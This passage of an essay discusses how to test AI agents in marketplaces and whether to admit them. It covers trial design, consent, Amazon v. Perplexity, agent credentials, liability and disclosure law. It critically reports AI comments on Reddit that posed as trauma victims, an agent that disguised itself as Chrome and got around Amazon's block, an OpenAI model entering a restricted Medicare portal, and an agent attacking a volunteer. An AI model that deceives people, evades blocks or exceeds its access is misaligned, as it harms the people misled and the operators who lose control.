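Researchers can measure how easily people can exploit an agent by paying them to try. For example, 100 people might each get an hour with an agent that runs a shop with $1,000 of stock, and keep a tenth of whatever they gain beyond an ordinary purchase. Another group would try the same with human shopkeepers, who earn more if they lose less. The test also needs a third group of ordinary customers, some with a valid reason for a refund, because otherwise an agent that refused everybody would get a perfect score.

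The average loss can be misleading. If 99 people get nothing and one takes the entire $1,000 stock, the average loss is only $10. Once that person posts the trick online, the next hundred customers can use it. In a better test, the first group could leave notes for a second group, and the testers would report how much more the second group takes. They should also report how long the first successful attempt took, since some customers will spend a whole afternoon trying.

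The researchers then reverse the roles by telling the agent to earn as much as it can while people try to buy something or get a refund. Human sellers on commission, with the same goods and customers, show how much pressure is normal. The researchers should look for lies as well as high prices, and check whether losses fall mostly on particular groups, such as older customers or those writing in a second language.

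This kind of test deliberately exposes people to harm. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares such research to medical trials that infect healthy volunteers, in which doctors use the lowest dose that will work and keep treatment ready. In the shop, customers could spend only money from the researchers, so nobody would lose their own, and they would know beforehand that the seller might try to take advantage of them. That warning would make some people more careful than they would be in a real shop, so the measured losses would probably be lower than real ones.

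### From the laboratory to a real market

A platform that wants to admit agents can start with shadow running. On Facebook Marketplace, for example, an agent could read the real messages a seller receives and draft a reply to each, while only the seller's own replies are sent. Reviewers then compare the two. They might find that the agent would have given out the seller's address before the seller had agreed to a visit. They can't learn how the buyer would have responded to a draft, because the buyer never sees it. The conversation always continues from the seller's reply, so shadow running tests an agent one reply at a time.

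The next step is to admit a few agents, perhaps for 2% of listings. Early success would be weak evidence of safety, because after *n* independent sales without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 pickups without a wasted trip, one pickup in a hundred might still fail. Some problems, such as crowding, also appear only when agents are common, so the platform would have to raise the quota in steps and treat each step as a new test.

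The test needs comparison towns without agents because sales also change for other reasons, such as Christmas or a rise in petrol prices. The platform could choose at random which towns admit agents. Hemming and Taljaard put the minimum at eight groups, four with the change and four without. There are 70 ways to pick four towns out of eight, so the most lopsided result in either direction would occur by chance 2 times in 70, or about 3%. There are only 20 ways to pick three towns out of six, so even the most lopsided result would occur by chance one time in ten. A test with eight towns would still detect only large effects. The towns should also be far enough apart that buyers rarely shop in more than one.

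If the platform plans to admit agents everywhere eventually, it can randomise the order in which towns join, which is called a stepped-wedge design. Towns still waiting serve as the comparison, but the results can mislead if the effects build up slowly, for instance if human sellers take months to give up.

Before the trial, the platform should decide what would stop it. One rule might be to stop if human sellers' completed sales fall 10% further than in the comparison towns. Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to each week's new data, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That risk may be acceptable, because the platform can resume a paused trial, while sellers can't easily recover lost customers. Some events should pause the trial the first time they happen, such as an agent sending a stranger to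 someone's home without permission.

Someone also has to be able to stop the agents quickly. Cartlidge and Cliff recount how the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally released old test code into live markets in August 2012. The firm made 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million, so a weekly review would have come too late.

### What the Reddit experiment got wrong

Field trials involve people who never signed up for them, and an experiment linked to the University of Zurich shows how this can go wrong. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, without the users' knowledge. The Decoder reported 1,783 comments, while the archive that moderators later released contains 1,532.

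In the Reddit experiment described in *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model picked one, and the system published it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from their past posts. In 43% of the released comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

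The researchers told the moderators in March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26, 2025. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They said they had checked every comment for harm. A moderator replied that the forum often helps researchers who ask first. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Losing that trust would harm everyone in the forum, including those who never read one of the AI comments.

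The study had been through an ethics review. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a university committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended informing participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. The university told 404 Media, for *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, that the committee's advice was not binding. The university also says that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. It nonetheless gave the principal investigator a formal warning, according to the moderators. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that nobody had approved the personalised replies.

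The secret study also failed to produce good evidence. Pursuit points out that it had no controls for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

People can agree to take part in a study without knowing which partner is an AI, so the argument that consent would have ruined the study is weak. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then talked with a randomly assigned person or AI without learning which it was. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025) offers a separate discussion site for experiments of this kind. Consent does have a scientific drawback, since people who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than usual. That is a reason to follow laboratory tests with an open field trial rather than a secret one.

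In a marketplace trial, sellers whose agents take part can consent individually. Buyers should see a notice before they send a message, with an easy way to reach a human seller instead. Consent is harder to get from people who are affected by the trial but never see the notice, such as sellers who lose customers to the agents. When individual consent isn't possible, Sen and colleagues recommend seeking approval from moderators or the platform, limiting people's exposure and explaining the study afterwards. They don't count accepting a website's terms of service as consent to research. Hemming and Taljaard also warn against randomising whole groups as a way to avoid asking individuals.

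A platform's approval isn't enough, because the platform may profit from admitting agents. People who sell there should have a say in the rules for stopping a test. Open-source projects have particular reason to insist that researchers ask them first. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel project's reviewers by sending it intentionally flawed code without telling the maintainers. A norm test would repeat that mistake if it sent agents to volunteers without telling them.

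### What an incident report should record

Even a good trial will miss rare failures, so platforms also need to learn from what goes wrong afterwards. The databases that supplied the 695 incidents described earlier rely mainly on news reports, which seldom contain enough detail to identify a cause. One database's entry on the Reddit experiment includes a statement, AI Incident Database's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), that clearly explains why the experiment was wrong but omits how many comments the accounts posted and how many people answered them.

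A useful report on the wasted trip in Toronto would give the time of every message, the model and its version, the seller's instructions, and the exact wording of the permission he had granted. The wording matters because the seller and the company disagree about what "Allow Always" should have covered. It would also record what the buyer knew about the agent, when a person first noticed the problem, and what each person lost. A report on a breach of local norms should include the rules the agent could see at the time. When an agent attacks a volunteer who rejected its code, investigators also need the operator's messages to the agent, which are lost if nobody keeps them.

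Such records contain private information, including the home address that caused the trouble. The public version could leave out names and addresses while an independent investigator keeps the full log. The reports should also include near misses, because a seller who spots an unwanted pickup in time to cancel it has found the same fault with much less harm.

The platform should also publish how many pickups agents arranged, so that anyone can work out a failure rate. Human sellers forget appointments too, so it should publish the same figures for sales that people arranged themselves.

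## Should agents use the same channels as people?

A platform that has tested agents still has to decide on what terms to admit them. Some argue that an agent should be able to go wherever its principal may go. Others would admit agents only if they identify themselves, and some researchers propose giving agents their own channels or markets. The highest-profile legal dispute over this question is about agents shopping on Amazon.

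### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025), Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. Kaba writes that in August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent at work in customers' own accounts, where the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

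Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes the complaint, which describes a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying. In March 2026, a federal district court issued a temporary order against shopping by Perplexity's Comet browser, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

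The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The requests to Amazon come from the user's own computer. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the user was therefore the one accessing Amazon, because the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and cancelled the temporary order. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

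Amazon's lawyer argued that the user can't be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, replies that Perplexity could ship a less powerful model that runs entirely on the user's machine. The shopping would then continue without Perplexity, and Amazon would probably be no happier. But the post also points out that a company could use such a browser to send requests its user never asked for, so traffic from someone's computer doesn't prove that they are directing it.

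The court limited its ruling to hacking law and noted that Amazon could still regulate agents' access to its store through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 21 the company filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse's shopping options. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

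### Letting agents go wherever their principals may

The argument for open admission is older than AI agents. Browser developers have long described the browser as a "user agent", meaning that it works for the person using it, not for the website. People use browsers to block ads, translate pages and have text read aloud without the site's permission. Educated Guesswork treats an AI agent as another feature of this kind. An agent could rank products by what the shopper wants and skip the ones that sellers paid to promote. It could also give many people something like the personal assistant that only executives can afford now. The post warns that if a shop's terms can ban agents, another site's terms could ban ad blockers, and that site could then sue the browser's maker.

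The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, says big companies too often use hacking law to bully people who make helpful tools. It also warns that Amazon's reading of the law could have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability.

These arguments are strongest when an agent reads a page or buys from a shop that sells to everyone. An ad blocker changes only what its own user sees, but an agent that messages every keyboard seller in a city takes up the time of people who didn't agree to it. The principal's right to choose their own software doesn't obviously cover that.

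Open admission can also put principals at legal risk. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may be the one breaking its terms. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who runs the law blog that published McCarthy (2026), asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's customers. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software, as he understands it, helped brokers grab scarce tickets. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had to sue the brokers instead.

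### Admitting only agents that identify themselves

Amazon argues that it needs to know which visitors are agents to watch for fraud and stop agents that harm its customers. Its spokesperson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for identifying agents that doesn't depend on Amazon's interests. People are more willing to deal with an agent if they know somebody is accountable for it, much as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when the ride-hailing company has checked the driver's identity.

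However, Kaba's letter asks Perplexity both to identify its agent and to respect whatever Amazon then decides about it. A shop that can recognise agents can also turn them all away, and sometimes has a financial reason to.

Suppose a shop earns $5 on a sale, plus $2 from the ads a human shopper sees. An order from an agent that ignores ads earns only the $5. If the shop blocks agents and a fraction *r* of the people using them come back to shop in person on the site, it earns an average of 7*r* dollars per blocked order. Blocking therefore earns more if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A dominant store can expect most of its customers to come back, but a small shop can't, so it has more reason to welcome agents.

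In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to be adopted early in markets where platforms such as LinkedIn and Airbnb help people find a match. An agent that can compare thousands of listings would do part of the platform's job, which gives the platform a reason to promote its own agent and keep others out. The platform may also have a better reason to restrict agents, since Shahidi and colleagues note that many employers already receive several times more applications than before because applying has become easier.

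Requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer if large platforms could refuse them only for stated reasons, such as fraud or overload. Otherwise, legitimate agents would have a reason to keep presenting themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers to avoid being blocked.

### How an agent credential works

Any software can claim to be Chrome, or to be a particular company's agent, so a site needs evidence that is harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, one of the methods that some shopping agents already use, relies on digital signatures:

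1. The company that runs the agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a known web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software signs the request with the private key. The signature covers details such as the site's name and an expiry time.
3. The site looks up the public key and checks that it fits the signature. Only someone with the private key could have made a signature that fits, and nobody can alter the signed details without spoiling it.
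4. The site admits the agent, slows it down or refuses it.

ChatGPT's agent signs its requests this way, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. The signature proves which company's agent sent the request, but not who the principal is, whether they approved the purchase or whether the agent will behave well.

Chan and colleagues suggest adding some of this information separately. One method, which they call identity binding, is to check the identity of a person or company and link it to a particular agent. Certificates could then record claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. A trusted intermediary could keep the principal's name private and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a lawsuit, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver.

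Someone who runs free software such as OpenClaw at home could publish her own key, but a shop that admits only agents from familiar companies would still turn her agent away. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and put people's safety at risk. An intermediary doesn't remove this danger, because hackers could steal its records.

### How a proof of personhood works

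An office worried about flooding may not mind whether people use agents, as long as nobody sends a thousand forms. A proof of personhood shows that a participant is a real person who hasn't already taken part, without revealing who they are. A typical system works like this:

1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a person and doesn't already have a credential. It may inspect an identity document or meet the applicant. A project called World scans people's irises.
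2. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When a service asks for proof, the phone combines the secret with the service's name to produce a tag. It also produces a mathematical proof that the tag comes from a signed secret, without revealing the secret itself.
4. The service accepts the entry if it hasn't seen the tag before. The same person always gets the same tag from that service but a different one elsewhere, so services can't use the tags to follow people around.

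A person can let an agent use their credential, so the system doesn't keep agents out. It also can't show that the person is honest or has read what was sent in their name. People can also rent out their credentials. If a reseller makes $50 on each concert ticket and the limit is four per person, every extra credential is worth up to $200, and plenty of people might lend theirs for $20. The system is more reliable when an extra credential is worth little.

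Some people would be shut out completely. According to the World Bank, roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have no suitable phone or don't want a company to scan their eyes. A benefits office would have to offer them another way in, such as a staffed counter.

### Who answers for an agent's promises

Knowing an agent's principal is most useful if the law holds the principal to what the agent agreed to. In the United States it often does, because nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. Ontario, where the keyboard sale took place, has a similar law. The seller was probably bound to the price Muse agreed to, but few buyers would go to court over a used keyboard.

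The American act also lets people undo some mistakes, such as typing 100 instead of 10 in an order, if the seller's system gave them no chance to correct the error, they report it promptly, and they don't keep the benefit. But this covers a person's own error in dealing with someone else's machine, so it wouldn't help the journalist whose own agent bought eggs for $31.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. Under that provision, the reporter who forged board minutes to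 get free goods from Anthropic's shop agent would have had no right to them, while a customer who accepted a low price for a metal cube probably would have had a right to the cube.

A company can also be liable when its agent gives false information. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused him the refund. It suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the website. The decision doesn't bind other courts,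 but it is hard to see why a company should be less responsible for a chatbot than for the rest of its website.

The Canadian tribunal and the Ninth Circuit both refused to treat software as a person. The tribunal held a company responsible for the chatbot on its website, while the Ninth Circuit placed responsibility on the shopper who had used a browser's agent. This leaves a gap when a flaw in a developer's product makes a customer's agent break a promise. The counterparty can claim from the customer, who may not have caused the problem, while the developer's terms may rule out any claim against the developer. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence.

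### What agents have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This rule has applied since August 2, 2026. A large company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. Since January 2026, another California law has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think they were human. That law doesn't cover bots used only for customer service.

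The laws in Paris and Los Angeles would not have applied to Usman, who was in Toronto. If he had been buying the keyboard in Paris, Meta would probably have had to make sure Muse told him it was an AI. In Los Angeles, the bot law might not have helped him, because the seller didn't know about the conversation and so can hardly have meant to deceive him. None of these rules requires an agent to say whom it acts for, although a counterparty needs that information to make a claim.

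### Who should report an agent's break-in

Disclosure rules assume that an agent is talking to someone, but in June 2026 one got into a government website without anyone there knowing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on September 10.

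*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations in late September and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the slow disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. OpenAI may not be responsible for all of the delay before the public found out. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too.

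Data protection laws mostly require whoever holds personal data to report a breach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, generally gives an organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to tell the regulator. Australia's main scheme also covers personal information and puts the duty on the organisation that holds it. These rules fit the Medicare case badly because the agency holding the files didn't know anything had happened, and the agent doesn't seem to have reached any personal information.

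The organisation running the agent is often the only one with a record of what it did, so it should have to tell the affected institution directly, within a few days of finding out. The deadline has to run from discovery because the organisation can't report something it hasn't noticed. But that would reward companies for not looking, so developers would also need a duty to review their agents' logs. The published dates don't show when OpenAI first realised what its model had done.

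A credential might have helped a little. If the model had signed its requests, the portal's logs would have contained OpenAI's name from the first day. But this works only if an agent keeps signing its requests while it does something it shouldn't, and credentials from companies that care about their reputations will do nothing to stop criminals.

The same duty could apply to consumer agents on a smaller scale. Meta had a record of the conversation with Usman and the seller didn't know about it, so Meta was better placed to notice that nobody had confirmed the visit. Chan and colleagues also propose tools for undoing an agent's actions. These could restore a cancelled booking, but not a family's lost evening or the confidentiality of a file that someone has already read.

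### Giving agents their own markets

Credentials and reporting duties deal with one agent at a time, but other problems arise from many agents acting together. Those problems are the main reason for keeping agents apart from people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another. The paper calls the sandbox's boundary permeable if events inside can affect the human economy and vice versa.

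With a fully permeable boundary, agents take part in the existing economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think this is where things are heading by default. A fully sealed sandbox would be useless, because agents couldn't obtain anything their principals want. The interesting designs lie in between. Agents could pay each other in their own currency, and people could supervise the points where it is exchanged for ordinary money. The 2010 flash crash might have spread to the wider economy, and this separation would make it less likely that a sudden crash among agents would do so.

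Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two assistants that are both trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for agent currency, which it can later spend on something its own user cares about more. Few people would bother to negotiate a trade like this, but agents could do it in seconds. Shahidi and colleagues similarly expect agents to make it practical to use some market designs that were too laborious for people.

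Agents can have a separate channel within an existing service, without a currency of their own. Chan and colleagues describe "agent channels" that keep agents' traffic apart from other traffic on a service such as Airbnb. The checkouts that ChatGPT and Google's agent use are an early version.

However, no single company can keep agents and people in separate channels across a whole market. A shop that makes agents use a separate channel may lose orders to competitors that let them use the ordinary pages. Forter's data shows how weak this separation can be, because the shift towards ordinary pages happened while separate checkouts were available.

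Separate channels can also be unfair, either to people who use agents or to people who don't. Suppose a clinic has 50 appointments for 100 patients, half of whom use agents, and reserves 25 appointments for each channel. Every patient has a 50% chance of getting one. If the number of patients with agents grows to 80, their chance falls to about 31%, while the other 20 patients all get appointments and five are left over. To stay fair, the clinic would have to keep adjusting the split and stop people from applying through both channels.

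Sellers face the opposite risk. If most customers send agents, and those agents look only in the agents' market, a plumber who answers her own messages won't hear about those customers' jobs.

### Speed, flooding, norms and exploitation

The table compares how the three approaches would address the main problems of mixed channels. It shows what each makes possible rather than measured results, because nobody has yet tested them against each other with human participants.

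| Problem | Open admission | Identified agents only | Separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Agents win any race to be first | The platform can delay agents' binding steps | Agents race only each other, if people have a reserved share |
| Flooding | Limits apply to accounts, which are easy to multiply | Limits can apply to principals | Agents' requests don't hold up people's, but someone still has to handle them |
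| Norm errors | The counterparty may blame the wrong person | The counterparty can ask for a human | The rules can be explicit, but errors return where agents meet people |
| Exploitation | Cheats are hard to trace | Cheats are easier to trace, but agents are easier to target | People are less exposed, but weak agents still face strong ones |

Open admission looks worst in most rows, partly because the table covers only cases where the channel's other rules stay the same. A clinic can remove the advantage of speed by assigning appointments by lottery, and it doesn't need to know which requests came from agents. Delaying only identified agents would reward those that hide what they are, a problem the clinic avoids by changing the rule for everyone.

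Flooding is harder to handle without some form of identity, because one person can get around a per-person limit by opening 50 accounts. Proof of personhood helps more here than an agent credential, because an agent company could sign a million requests without showing whether they came from a million people or from ten. But when a million people each have one honest request, neither kind of proof reduces the work of handling them, and a separate queue only moves that work elsewhere.

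An entrance policy won't make an agent behave well, but identification does help people deal with harm afterward. The volunteer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked could have complained to its operator if he had known who that was. Some places may reasonably want a stricter rule than any in the table. For example, an agent that worked on matplotlib's beginner issues would defeat their purpose even if it had a perfect credential.

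Identifying an agent can make it an easier target for exploitation. A shop could reduce that risk by letting its agent prove a limit on its authority as well as its identity. For example, a certificate could show that the agent needs a manager's approval to sell below a certain price, without revealing that price, which could discourage hagglers.
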